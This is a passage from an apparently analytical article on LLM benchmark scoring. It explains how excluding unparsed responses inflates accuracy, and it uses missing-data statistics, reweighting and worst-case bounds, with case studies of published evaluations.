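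Evaluators can bypass these rules without meaning to. A custom scorer may return `None`, as the function in the code above does. Inspect then records no score for the response and does not add it to the unscored count. In the running example, the summary would show 80% accuracy, 600 scored responses and no unscored ones, and the only sign of the missing responses would be that 600 is less than 1,000. A scorer may also record several values for each response. If one is missing, the evaluator can have Inspect raise an error, skip the response or count it as zero. But if the value is NaN, Inspect always skips it, even when the evaluator has chosen zero.

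UK AISI's division of responsibility is sensible, but it has no category for a parser that fails to read a clear answer. "One hundred and eighty-six pencils" would count as a failure by the model. UK AISI advises evaluators to use extraction rules that match the format requested in the task, but this only reduces the problem, since models don't always follow the requested format. A grader's failure can also depend on the tested model. A very long or garbled response is probably harder to grade than a short one. If the grader's verdicts are more often unreadable for such responses, excluding those cases will favor models that often give long or garbled responses.

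### The dispute over exclusion

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes the 1.3% of responses that its parser could not read, on the grounds that the tested model was at fault. UK AISI also attributes such responses to the model but counts them as wrong. UK AISI's approach is more convincing, because a model that answers a subtraction problem with two contradictory numbers has not solved it.

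The paper's breakdown of the failures doesn't support excluding them either, since all three groups provide information about the model. In 47% of the failures the model gave several contradictory answers, and in another 22% it produced output such as one character repeated endlessly. In both cases the answer is absent, so a careful reader would mark the response wrong. The remaining 31% are the buried answers mentioned earlier, and it is best to find and grade them.

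It is also unclear whether the paper excluded unparsed responses. Its evaluation pseudocode adds one to the count of correct answers when an answer passes the check, adds one to the total, and divides the count by the total. No step skips an unparsed response. The total must rise for every response, right or wrong, because otherwise every model would score 100%. If the software follows the pseudocode, unparsed responses count as wrong, and the reported accuracy is A, not Q.

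This hardly matters for the paper's average results, because with coverage of 98.7%, A and Q can differ by at most 1.3 percentage points. The gap may be larger for individual models, since the paper's instruction-following scores range from 83.85% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.27% for Qwen3-14B, which suggests that some models' responses failed to parse much more often than others'.

The policy would matter much more in the paper's experiment with short responses. Limiting responses to 1,024 tokens lowered the accuracy of the model Phi-4-reasoning from 72.23% to 53.48%. The reasoning models used about 1,000 tokens on average under this limit, so many of their responses were presumably cut off. Excluding the cut-off responses that had no answer would have hidden much of the drop, because the accuracy would then have covered only the responses that finished in time. The paper presents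 the drop as a serious weakness of reasoning models, which is persuasive only if unfinished responses are counted as wrong.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, keep unreadable responses in the denominator. They tested ten models on 123 contracts and asked whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements. A valid response had to contain a permitted label for every statement. Any other response counted as incorrect, so a model that omitted one label could lose all 17 points. The same rule applied to two reasoning models whose working and answer shared a limit of 32,768 tokens. If a model reached the limit before giving its labels, the response counted as a failure. They report the share of valid responses beside the accuracy. They score only first attempts and report retries after service faults separately.

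Zhang and colleagues do exclude invalid responses from one analysis, which compares a model's answers to the same question under different conditions. They need a valid answer under both conditions to tell whether the answer changed. They print the number of usable pairs beside each result, between 87 and 90 out of a planned 90, so readers can see how few were lost. Exclusion is easy to accept here because there is no way to tell whether the answer changed in the missing pairs. When measuring accuracy, however, a response without an answer still has an obvious score of zero.

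*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) applies a stricter version of this policy to 15 models' answers to 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. McGee and colleagues scored an answer as incorrect if the model said it could not reach a conclusion, or if a technical error or content filter prevented any response, because "neither constitutes a correct answer regardless of the reason". Inspect would not normally count a technical error against the model, which seems better because a failed request is not evidence about the model's knowledge of statistics.

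Some of the "no conclusion" responses are harder to score fairly. Seven questions on one of the exams relied on results from an earlier question, which the models could not have known because they saw each question on its own. A model that correctly pointed this out scored zero, even though guessing a letter would sometimes have earned the point. McGee and colleagues report how often each model gave no conclusion or no response, so readers can at least separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. Excluding the faulty questions only for the models that spotted the problem would also have been unfair, because the models that guessed would still have been scored on them. It would be better to remove those questions for every model.

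## When the parsed subset overstates accuracy, and by how much

In the running example, accuracy is 80% on the parsed responses but 60% when a careful reader grades all 1,000. The 20-point difference is a selection effect, due entirely to which responses the parser could parse. Its size depends on how many responses are unparsed and how often those are correct.

Let q₀ be the share of unparsed responses that contain a correct answer. In the example it is 120 out of 400, or 30%. Full-reading accuracy is the average of the parsed and unparsed groups, weighted by their sizes:

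R = C × Q + (1 − C) × q₀

Subtracting this from Q gives the overstatement:

Q − R = Q − C × Q − (1 − C) × q₀ = (1 − C) × (Q − q₀)

In the running example, the overstatement is 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The next table gives it, in percentage points, for other values.

| Coverage | Q − q₀ = 10 points | 30 points | 50 points | 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
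| 95% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |

An evaluator who knows only C and Q can find the right row but not the right column. At 99% coverage this hardly matters, because the error is at most one point whatever the unparsed responses contain. At 80% coverage, the error for a model with a Q of 80% could be anywhere from 0 to 16 points.

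Statisticians often write the same result as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the average of the recorded values minus the average of all values equals the covariance between being recorded and the value itself, divided by the share recorded. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, start from the same equation. To apply it here, give every response a 1 or 0 for "parsed" and a 1 or 0 for "correct". The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

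Cov(parsed, correct) = C × Q − C × R = 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.12

Dividing by C gives 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 again.

The identity is algebraic and needs no statistical assumptions, but Meng adds that the recorded values must be trustworthy. A parser that records a number from the working as the answer breaks this condition and makes Q inaccurate for a reason unrelated to selection. Like the running example, the calculations below assume that the parser never misreads an answer.

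### Which way the error goes

Conditional accuracy overstates accuracy over all responses if unparsed responses are right less often than parsed ones, and understates it if they are right more often. If both groups are right equally often, conditional accuracy is exact no matter how few responses were parsed.

In this invented example, Q is too low. A model answers 80 of 100 questions quickly, in the required format, and gets 48 right, so Q is 60%. It works through the other 20 more carefully and gets 18 right, but puts each answer in a LaTeX box that the parser ignores. With all 100 answers counted, R is 66%, and the formula gives 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.06. Something similar could happen with a model like Llama-3 70B, whose unparsed responses often contained the right answer.

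Absent answers make such cases much less likely, because a response without an answer can't be right. To see how much they contribute, split the unparsed responses into the share of all responses with an absent answer, *a*, and the share with a missed answer, *m*. If q_m is the accuracy of the missed answers, the overstatement becomes:

Q − R = a × Q + m × (Q − q_m)

In the running example, 120 of the 250 missed answers are right, so q_m is 48%. The absent answers contribute 0.15 × 0.80 = 12 points to the overstatement, and the missed answers contribute 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.48) = 8 points. The absent answers' contribution is never negative, so Q can be too low only if the missed answers are right more often than the parsed ones, by enough to offset that contribution.

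Sometimes Q is too high even if every missed answer is right. In the example, getting all 250 right would bring R to only 73%, still below Q. In general, Q must be too high whenever absent answers make up more than 1 − Q of the unparsed responses. In the example, the threshold is 20% and the actual share is 37.5%. For a model with a Q of 95%, the threshold is only 5%. A strong reasoning model that sometimes runs out of tokens could easily exceed that, although the overstatement will be small if its coverage is high.

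In one of Kim and Choi's experiments, Q rose without any clear improvement in the model. They tested LaViDa, a model that answers questions about images, twice on the same 191 questions. When LaViDa generated text in a single block of 128 tokens, coverage was 100% and accuracy was 41.9%. When it used blocks of eight tokens, coverage fell to 91.6%, Q rose to 43.4% and A fell to 39.8%. These percentages imply 16 unparsed responses. If four of the 16 contained a right answer, R would be the same under both settings, so neither the rise in Q nor the fall in A is good evidence that the model reached the right answer more or less often.

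### Three types of missing data

Whether an evaluator can correct the overstatement without reading the unparsed responses depends on why they are unparsed. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, concluded that for an analyst to ignore the process that causes data to go missing when inferring how an estimate varies from sample to sample, the missing data must be "missing at random" and the observed data "observed at random". Statisticians now use three categories, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* attributes to Rubin's paper.

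Data are missing completely at random if every response has the same chance of going missing, as when a storage fault corrupts one saved response in ten regardless of the question or answer. In that case, q₀ equals Q apart from chance variation, so Q needs no correction.

The second category is confusingly called "missing at random". The chance that a response goes missing depends on features the evaluator has recorded, such as question difficulty, but among responses with the same features it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the running example, the parser reads 84% of responses to easy questions and 36% of responses to hard ones. If it were equally likely to read right and wrong responses within each group, the responses would be missing at random. Q would be too high because easy questions are overrepresented, but reweighting could correct it.

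Data are missing not at random if the chance of being missing still depends on the outcome after the evaluator controls for the recorded features. Suppose a model answers two equally hard questions. It solves one and writes out the answer, but runs out of tokens on the other without finding a solution. Difficulty can't explain why the parser could read only the first response, so reweighting by difficulty can't correct for it.

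*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three categories of missing data by deleting entries from a table of models' right and wrong answers. For data missing not at random, it deletes only wrong answers. q₀ is then zero, so counting every missing response as wrong gives the correct accuracy, while excluding missing responses overstates it by the largest possible amount. The paper lists safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, which seems mistaken because a safety filter responds to the content of a question. It also gives questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random, which is more plausible.

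Most parsing failures fall in the third category because some responses contain no answer. These responses are always wrong and always unparsed, so even among equally hard questions, wrong responses are more likely than correct ones to be unparsed, unless the answers the parser missed happen to offset this. The scores of responses with no answer aren't strictly missing, but an evaluator can't tell without reading a response whether it has no answer or the parser missed one.

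*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tested whether parsing failures and failed requests were related to the model, subject, question difficulty and response length. The results suggested that the failures were not completely random. No such test can distinguish answers missing at random from answers missing not at random, because that would require knowing how often the unparsed responses are right. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the assumption that data are missing at random "non-refutable" for this reason.

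### Reweighting by difficulty

Reweighting gives more weight to the kinds of response that the parser often failed to read. To work it through, we need to know how the right answers in the running example divide between easy and hard questions. Suppose they divide like this:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 500 | 500 |
| Parsed | 420 | 180 |
| Parsed and right | 378 (90%) | 102 (56.7%) |
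| Unparsed | 80 | 320 |
| Unparsed but right | 40 (50%) | 80 (25%) |

The evaluator knows the first four rows but not the last. Easy and hard questions each make up half of the test, so the reweighted accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 56.7% = 73.3%.

Kim and Wang describe two ways to calculate such weights, which give the same result here. The first divides each group's share of the full set by its share of the observed set. Easy questions get a weight of 50/70, or about 0.71, and hard ones 50/30, or about 1.67. The second, inverse-probability weighting, counts each parsed response as 1 divided by its chance of being parsed, so a parsed response to a hard question counts as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, responses. The estimated number of right answers is 378/0.84 + 102/0.36, or about 733 out of 1,000.

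Both methods assume that, within each group, whether a response can be parsed is unrelated to whether it is correct. They also require the parser to read at least some responses in every group. If it had read no responses to hard questions, there would be no parsed responses to give the extra weight to.

In the example, reweighting removes only about 7 of the 20 points of overstatement. The other 13 remain because, even among questions of the same difficulty, unparsed responses are right much less often than parsed ones. Reweighting on more features, such as response length or whether the response hit the token limit, might remove more. But the evaluator can't tell from the parsed responses whether it has included enough features.

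Reweighting can also make the estimate worse. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites earlier work which found that the usual weighting of survey responses may increase bias when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond. Suppose that 90% of the unparsed responses in both difficulty groups were right answers in an unusual format. R would be 84%. The unweighted figure of 80% would be 4 points too low, and the reweighted figure of 73.3% would be nearly 11 points too low.

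*MIRROR*'s main result was a 72.9% reduction in a failure rate between two conditions, calculated from complete cases only. Inverse-probability weighting also gave 72.9%, but counting missing responses as incorrect gave 55.5%. The agreement between the first two figures shows only that the recorded features had little effect on the result, so the missing responses could still have biased it. When *MIRROR* allowed for moderate departures from the missing-at-random assumption, the reduction ranged from 12.3% to 77.8%. About 28% of the data in the relevant experiment was missing because of failed requests to the models' providers, so counting it all as incorrect was probably too harsh.

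### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also make no assumption about the unparsed responses and ask what accuracies remain possible. The economist Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the answer for any average of partly observed data. For accuracy, the argument takes one step. The only unknown in R = C × Q + (1 − C) × q₀ is q₀, which must lie between 0 and 1. Therefore:

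C × Q ≤ R ≤ C × Q + (1 − C)

In the running example, R lies between 48%, if every unparsed response is wrong, and 88%, if all of them are right. The lower bound equals overall accuracy, A. The gap between the bounds is 1 − C, or 40 points, and doesn't depend on Q.

Manski's example comes from a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 (33%) had a home. The share of all 106 men who had a home was between 21/106 (20%), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 63/106 (59%), if all of them did.

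These bounds are wide, but they are the narrowest that the data alone can support, as Molinari (2020) proves in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. Each bound, and each value between them, corresponds to a possible set of missing outcomes, so the data cannot rule it out.

The bounds also mean that Q can be too high by at most (1 − C) × Q, which is 32 points in the example, and too low by at most (1 − C) × (1 − Q), which is 8 points. Whenever Q is above 50%, the possible overstatement is larger than the possible understatement, even before we consider absent answers.

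Dominitz and Manski recommend that pollsters who know nothing about nonrespondents report the midpoint of the bounds, because it has the smallest possible maximum error. Here the midpoint is 68%, which can't be off by more than 20 points. But the midpoint treats half of the unparsed responses as right, which makes less sense for a benchmark, where many may contain no answer, than for a two-candidate election, where nonrespondents could favor either candidate. Reporting both bounds is more informative.

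### Why more questions don't help

*Semantic Apertures* (2026) and *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) both report worst-case bounds and warn against confusing them with confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions.

With 100,000 questions in the example instead of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval around the lower bound would shrink from about ±3 points to about ±0.3. The bounds themselves would stay at about 48% and 88%, because the parser would still fail on 40% of the responses. Molinari draws the same distinction and notes that only a different kind of data would help, such as one with fewer missing values. For a language model, that could mean a higher token limit or a better parser. Raising coverage from 60% to 95% would narrow the gap between the bounds from 40 points to 5.

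Meng makes the point by rewriting the covariance formula as a product of three factors:

Q − R = r × √((1 − C)/C) × s

Here *r* is the correlation between "parsed" and "correct", and *s* is the standard deviation of "correct". In the running example the product is 0.5 × 0.816 × 0.490 = 0.20. The formula doesn't include the number of questions. Meng estimates that in a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. If the survey had covered 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, that correlation would have made it no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The correlation in the running example, 0.5, is a hundred times larger in magnitude.

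A large sample makes this worse in one respect, as Meng points out, because it narrows the confidence interval around a figure that may be far from the truth.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Assumptions that limit how often the unparsed responses are right can narrow the bounds. Dominitz and Manski describe one kind that sets a range for q₀ and another that limits how far q₀ may be from Q. They apply the first kind to a summer 2024 poll with a 1.4% response rate. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the poll's total margin of error was 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents supported Trump reduced it to 19.7 points.

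Several assumptions of this kind are possible in the running example, where R is in fact 60%:

| What the evaluator assumes or knows | Possible values of R |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the unparsed responses | 48% to 88% |
| They are right no more often than parsed responses | 48% to 80% |
| The same, separately for easy and hard questions | 48% to 73.3% |
| 150 of them contain no answer | 48% to 73% |
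| Between 10% and 50% of them are right | 52% to 68% |
| They are right exactly as often as parsed responses of the same difficulty | 73.3% |

It is often reasonable to assume that unparsed responses are right no more often than parsed ones, because parsing tends to fail more on harder questions. Under this assumption, Q is an upper limit on accuracy rather than an estimate of it. If the assumption holds separately for easy and hard questions, the reweighted accuracy is the upper limit instead. Using the reweighted figure this way is safer than treating it as the corrected accuracy. Both assumptions can fail when a model often gives right answers in the wrong format.

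Knowing each question's difficulty narrows the bounds only if we also assume something about the unparsed responses at each difficulty level. Without such an assumption, accuracy in the example lies between 75.6% and 91.6% on easy questions and between 20.4% and 84.4% on hard ones. The lower bounds average to 48% and the upper bounds to 88%, the same as before.

The fourth row of the table relies on a fact the evaluator can check, which is that the response contains no answer. Once that is established, the response counts as wrong at both bounds. *Semantic Apertures* follows this rule by counting invalid outputs as incorrect throughout and applying the bounds only to technical failures that left no response to score.

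The last row gives a single figure, but it is wrong by 13 points, and the data contain no sign of the error. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski's 2003 book calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Evaluators usually have little need to accept this trade-off for parsing failures. Unlike a pollster, who can't make people answer the phone, an evaluator who saved the responses can read some of the unparsed ones and estimate q₀ directly.

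A language model could do some of this reading. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using language models to extract information from text related to the missing values, then using it to tighten the bounds. The method allows for biased extraction but still needs assumptions about how the model's output relates to the true values.

When two models are compared, their uncertainties add up. Manski (1988) showed that the lowest possible difference between two averages is the lower bound of one minus the upper bound of the other. If two models both have 95% coverage, their bounds are each 5 points wide, and the bounds on the difference between them are 10 points wide. If they differ by 3 points in overall accuracy, either could be more accurate once every response is read. Even a modest share of unparsed responses can therefore matter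 when the effect is small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measures how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a model's later ones. It left 7.09% of responses unparsed, so the estimated effect of −0.17 standard deviations could have been anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03.

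## Measured effects on scores, rankings and comparisons between conditions

In published evaluations, the treatment of unparsed responses has changed scores by from less than half a percentage point to almost 30 points. The size of the change depends on the two quantities in the overstatement formula, coverage and the gap in accuracy between parsed and unparsed responses. Both vary so much between evaluations that a small effect in one evaluation does not reliably predict a small effect in another.

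### Single scores

One of the smallest effects comes from a test of whether models can spot mistakes in medical notes. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The model sees one note at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it flags the note with the error and clears the other, so random guessing would succeed on about 25% of pairs.

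Zhang and Beheshti exclude a pair if the parser can't read either one of the verdicts. As a check, they filled in the missing verdicts at random, using the model's overall accuracy. The two methods gave the same average score for eight models. Exclusion gave a slightly lower score for six and a slightly higher score for one, in each case by less than half a point.

The two methods give similar scores largely because only 9 of the 240 runs had more than 5% unparsed verdicts. The check is also weaker than it looks, because filling in verdicts at the model's usual accuracy assumes, as exclusion does, that unparsed verdicts would have been right about as often as parsed ones. The scores would therefore be similar even if the parser had failed mainly on the hardest notes. Exclusion probably gives slightly lower scores because the models tended to give both notes in a pair the same verdict, which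 counts as a failure on that pair, and filling in verdicts at random makes this less common.

A few runs also had unparsed rates well above the average. In the worst one, 24.5% of UltraMedical 8B's verdicts on Chinese notes were unparsed, which removes between 25 and 49 of the 100 pairs. If the model succeeded on 18.4% of the remaining pairs, its average on that test set, counting the excluded pairs as failures would lower its score to between 9% and 14%. The paper's main finding would still hold, because 13 of the 15 models score below 25% and counting unparsed verdicts as failures could only lower their scores.

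Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, report a somewhat larger effect. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts. Of the 52,500 judgments, 94.2% could be parsed. They dropped the rest, then recalculated the error rate twice, counting every unparsed judgment first as "agrees" and then as "disagrees". The error rate changed by at most 0.061.

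The total error rate is the share of wrong responses that the model accepted plus the share of right responses that it rejected, so it can range from 0 to 2. If half of the responses are right, a change of 0.061 in this rate corresponds to about three points of accuracy, not 6.1.

The effect could also be larger than 0.061. Counting every unparsed judgment as "agrees" raises the model's error rate on wrong responses but lowers it on right ones, and the two changes partly cancel. Counting every unparsed judgment as an error would raise a total error rate of 0.13 by about 0.11 if 5.8% of judgments were unparsed in each group.

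The failures also clustered on particular questions. Zhang and Martinez excluded a response from the analysis of a given model and prompt if they could parse fewer than three of its ten judgments. This removed 204 of the 5,250 combinations of response, model and prompt, each with at least eight unparsed judgments. These combinations made up under 4% of the total but more than half of all unparsed judgments. When a model failed to give a readable verdict on a response, asking it again often didn't help.

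Coverage was slightly lower, at 92.8%, for Mistral 7B in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, where removing documents with unparsed answers raised accuracy by about three points. The study ran three prompts on every document and removed a document if the parser failed under any of them. Accuracy on the remaining documents was about 60%, so the three-point rise implies that the model was right on very roughly one in six of the removed documents. It could be right on some of them because the parser may have failed under only one prompt. The gap in accuracy between the remaining and removed documents was more than 40 points, but it had only a modest effect because so few documents were removed.

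The largest effects come from a mathematics test with much lower coverage. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) studied whether a model solves competition problems better when it first sees a related problem. In a pilot, about half of the answers were truncated. In the condition with the ideal reference problem, reported accuracy was 63.6%, but accuracy on the complete answers was 82.9%.

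In the pilot conditions that included a reference problem, between 50% and 53% of answers were truncated. The two accuracies are consistent only if between 44% and 47% of these truncated answers were marked correct, which seems high for unfinished work. Some answers may have stated the right value before the cutoff, but the grading may also have been too generous. Counting every truncated answer as wrong would have lowered accuracy to about 40%. Rashid and Kellis discarded the pilot because truncation differed between conditions.

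In their main run, the reasoning model DeepSeek-v4-flash attempted 210 problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and a second model graded every answer, including the truncated ones. Without a reference problem, 146 answers were complete, and 144 of those were right. Two of the 64 truncated answers were also right, because they had stated the correct value before the cutoff. Accuracy was therefore 69.5% over all problems but 98.6% on the complete answers.

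In the next table, coverage is the share of complete answers, except for Mistral 7B, where it is the share of documents that the parser could read under all three prompts.

| | Coverage | Accuracy gap between kept and removed responses | Rise in accuracy from removing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, document classification | 93% | about 42 points | about 3 points |
| Mathematics pilot, ideal reference problem | 47–50% | 36–39 points | 19.3 points |
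| Mathematics main run, no reference problem | 69.5% | 95.5 points | 29.1 points |

The first two rows have similar accuracy gaps, so their effects differ almost entirely because of coverage. The main run had better coverage than the pilot but a larger effect, because its truncated answers were almost never right.

Rashid and Kellis report 69.5% as the headline accuracy and use the complete answers only to explain it. They conclude that it mostly reflects whether a solution fits within the token limit. An evaluator who reported only the 98.6% would have implied that the model had nearly mastered these problems. The model may well be able to solve many of the other 64 with more tokens, but the run doesn't show that. Raising the limit in stages had already cut truncation from 80% to 50% to 31%, so the problems still truncated were probably among the hardest.

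### Rankings

Differences in coverage between models can change their ranking, even if the effect on each score is small. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of interpreting a person's date and time of birth. The benchmark has 2,492 multiple-choice questions, with 1,454 about the rules ("Theory") and 1,038 about interpreting a particular chart ("Case"). Accuracy here means agreement with an answer key that a language model produced, and does not measure whether the predictions come true.

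Li and Huang count invalid answers as wrong in their main results, which puts Kimi-K3 first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third. Excluding invalid answers moves Qwen to first and GLM to third.

| | Invalid answers | Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | Accuracy on valid answers | Valid answers, reweighted by task | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 124 | 75.6% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 75.6–80.5% |
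| GLM-5.3 | 6 | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.2–75.3% | 75.1–75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 149 | 74.8% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 74.8–80.8% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published results. Reweighting corrects for the uneven split of invalid answers between the two tasks. Across all six models, 258 of the 306 invalid answers were on Case questions, where the models do much worse. On valid answers, Kimi scored 86.34% on Theory and 68.77% on Case, and Qwen scored 86.07% and 69.47%. Theory makes up 58.3% of the full test, so Kimi's reweighted accuracy is 0.583 × 86.34 + 0.417 × 68.77, or about 79.0%. The same calculation gives about 79.2% for Qwen.

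Reweighting thus removes only about half a point of the four or five that each model gained from exclusion. The rest depends on how often the invalid answers would have been right compared with valid answers to the same type of question, which can't be determined from the valid answers.

Kimi is ahead of GLM on this set of questions however the invalid answers are treated, because Kimi gave 1,883 right answers and GLM would have only 1,877 even if all six of its invalid answers were right. Qwen's position is much less certain because it had only six fewer right answers than GLM but 149 invalid ones. If Qwen had guessed a letter for each of these, it would have gained about 37 right answers on average, enough to move well ahead of GLM.

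Whether Qwen should get those points depends on why the answers were invalid. Li and Huang reached the models through several services, and one of them accounted for 278 of the 306 invalid answers. Its responses were invalid 8.5% of the time, while DeepSeek's own service returned no invalid answers in 4,984 responses. The service with the most failures handled mostly Case questions, which may partly explain why failures were concentrated on that harder task. The difference between services suggests that at least some of the failures were technical and should not count against the models.

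The service can't be the whole explanation, because GLM also used it for many questions and had only six invalid answers. Most of the invalid records, 292 of 306, contained reasoning but no usable answer. None of them had reached a recorded length limit. Long responses may have been more likely to be interrupted. The two DeepSeek models used about three and five times as many tokens per question on Case as on Theory, so such interruptions would still remove mostly hard questions, even if the service caused them.

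The order of the top three models wouldn't be reliable even with perfect coverage. Li and Huang compared every pair of models on the original 3,000 questions and found no statistically significant difference among these three. That doesn't prove they are equally good, but a lead of a few tenths of a point in any column of the table is weak evidence that one is better.

The treatment of invalid answers also affects how much harder Case appears to be than Theory. With invalid answers counted as wrong, Kimi's accuracy was 25.2 points lower on Case than on Theory, close to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's drop of 26.7 points. With invalid answers excluded, Kimi's drop was only 17.6 points, while DeepSeek's was still 26.7 because it had no invalid answers. Every model did worse on Case under both methods, but how the models' drops compared depended on the method.

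### Splitting a difference in accuracy

Because overall accuracy is coverage times conditional accuracy, a change in it can be split into a part that goes with each. If C₁, Q₁ and A₁ describe one condition and C₂, Q₂ and A₂ another, the split that Kim and Choi use is:

A₂ − A₁ = (C₂ − C₁) × (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + (Q₂ − Q₁) × (C₁ + C₂)/2

The first term is the change in coverage multiplied by the average conditional accuracy. The second is the change in conditional accuracy multiplied by the average coverage. If we expand both terms, the products C₂Q₁ and C₁Q₂ cancel, which leaves C₂Q₂ − C₁Q₁. Using the averages avoids an arbitrary choice between multiplying the change in coverage by Q₁ or by Q₂, which would give slightly different splits.

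Kim and Choi applied this to models that answer questions about images. Each model answered the same questions under two prompts, one asking it to reason first and the other asking for only the letter of the answer. The next table shows the effect of switching from the first prompt to the second. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the two terms don't always add up exactly to the change because of rounding.

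| Model and benchmark | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Change in overall accuracy | Coverage term | Conditional-accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, V*Bench | 90.6% → 99.5% | 52.6% → 52.6% | +4.8 | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron, M³CoT | 73.5% → 88.8% | 74.1% → 78.3% | +15.0 | +11.7 | +3.4 |
| Nemotron, ScienceQA | 69.2% → 90.2% | 82.3% → 84.8% | +19.5 | +17.6 | +2.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, V*Bench | 84.3% → 91.1% | 64.0% → 64.4% | +4.7 | +4.4 | +0.4 |
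| LaViDa, V*Bench | 84.8% → 66.5% | 46.9% → 43.3% | −11.0 | −8.3 | −2.7 |

The split suggests that Nemotron's overall accuracy was much lower with reasoning because it more often failed to give a readable answer, not because it became much worse at answering questions. Its responses were limited to 128 tokens, so many were probably cut off before they reached an answer. LaViDa had the same limit but gave a readable answer less often when asked for only a letter than when asked to reason, so a short answer format doesn't guarantee better coverage.

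The coverage term is larger in all five rows, but the two terms can have opposite signs. With shorter text blocks in the test described earlier, LaViDa's Q rose while its A fell. The formula splits the 2.1-point loss in A into −3.6 points for coverage and +1.4 for conditional accuracy, with a 0.1-point difference due to rounding.

The split is only arithmetic, and neither term measures a cause. In the running example, the parser extracted 600 answers, 480 of them right, and missed another 250, of which 120 were right. Suppose a new prompt makes the model write those 250 answers in a readable format without changing any of them. Coverage rises from 60% to 85%, and overall accuracy rises from 48% to 60%. But conditional accuracy, Q, falls from 80% to 70.6%, because the newly readable answers are right less often. The formula gives +18.8 points for coverage and −6.8 for conditional accuracy.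 The second figure looks like a loss of ability, even though the model gave the same answers as before.

If a new prompt lets the parser read more answers to hard questions, Q may fall even though the model has improved on every type of question. Q may also rise without any improvement, because the new prompt has made answers to hard questions unreadable. A positive conditional-accuracy term is therefore good evidence of better answers only if the parser reads answers to much the same questions under both conditions.

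### Apparent gains from shorter answers

Developers often ask models for shorter answers to save money, and these answers can also appear more accurate if the parser failed to read many of the answers to the original prompt. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) compared eight models' answers in full sentences with answers in a clipped style that leaves out words such as articles and prepositions. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, appeared to rise by 35.3 points with the clipped style, while the share of responses that the parser could read rose from 49% to 88%.

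If unparsed responses counted as wrong in both conditions, the increase in coverage could account for the entire gain. If accuracy on parsed responses stayed at about 90%, the extra 39 points of coverage would add about 35 points to overall accuracy. If accuracy on parsed responses averaged 80%, the extra coverage would add about 31 points, which is still most of the gain.

The worst-case bounds are less informative. Correct answers among the unparsed responses could add up to 51 points to full-sentence accuracy and up to 12 points to clipped accuracy. The true change in accuracy could therefore be anywhere from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 47, so even a measured difference of 35 points doesn't show which condition was more accurate.

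Adeyemi and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the parser rather than to better reasoning. That seems right, although parsing may have failed for two different reasons. The full-sentence condition asked for step-by-step reasoning within 400 tokens, so some of the unparsed responses were probably truncated. In those cases, the shorter style would help the user, who would get an answer instead of an unfinished calculation. If the full-sentence responses did contain answers that the parser missed, the user would gain nothing from the shorter style.

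To guard against such cases, Adeyemi and colleagues report an accuracy gain from a shorter style only if the parser could read at least 95% of the full-sentence responses. Applying this rule to the baseline makes sense, because unparsed answers there make the shorter style look better. But the baseline could still lose up to five points to unparsed responses, so the rule offers little protection when the claimed gain is only two or three points. It also doesn't address the opposite error, in which a shorter style seems to reduce accuracy because the parser reads fewer of the short answers.

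### When missing answers depend on the condition

A comparison between conditions can still be fair if they all lose answers to the same questions, but it can be misleading if they lose answers to different questions, even when they lose a similar share overall.

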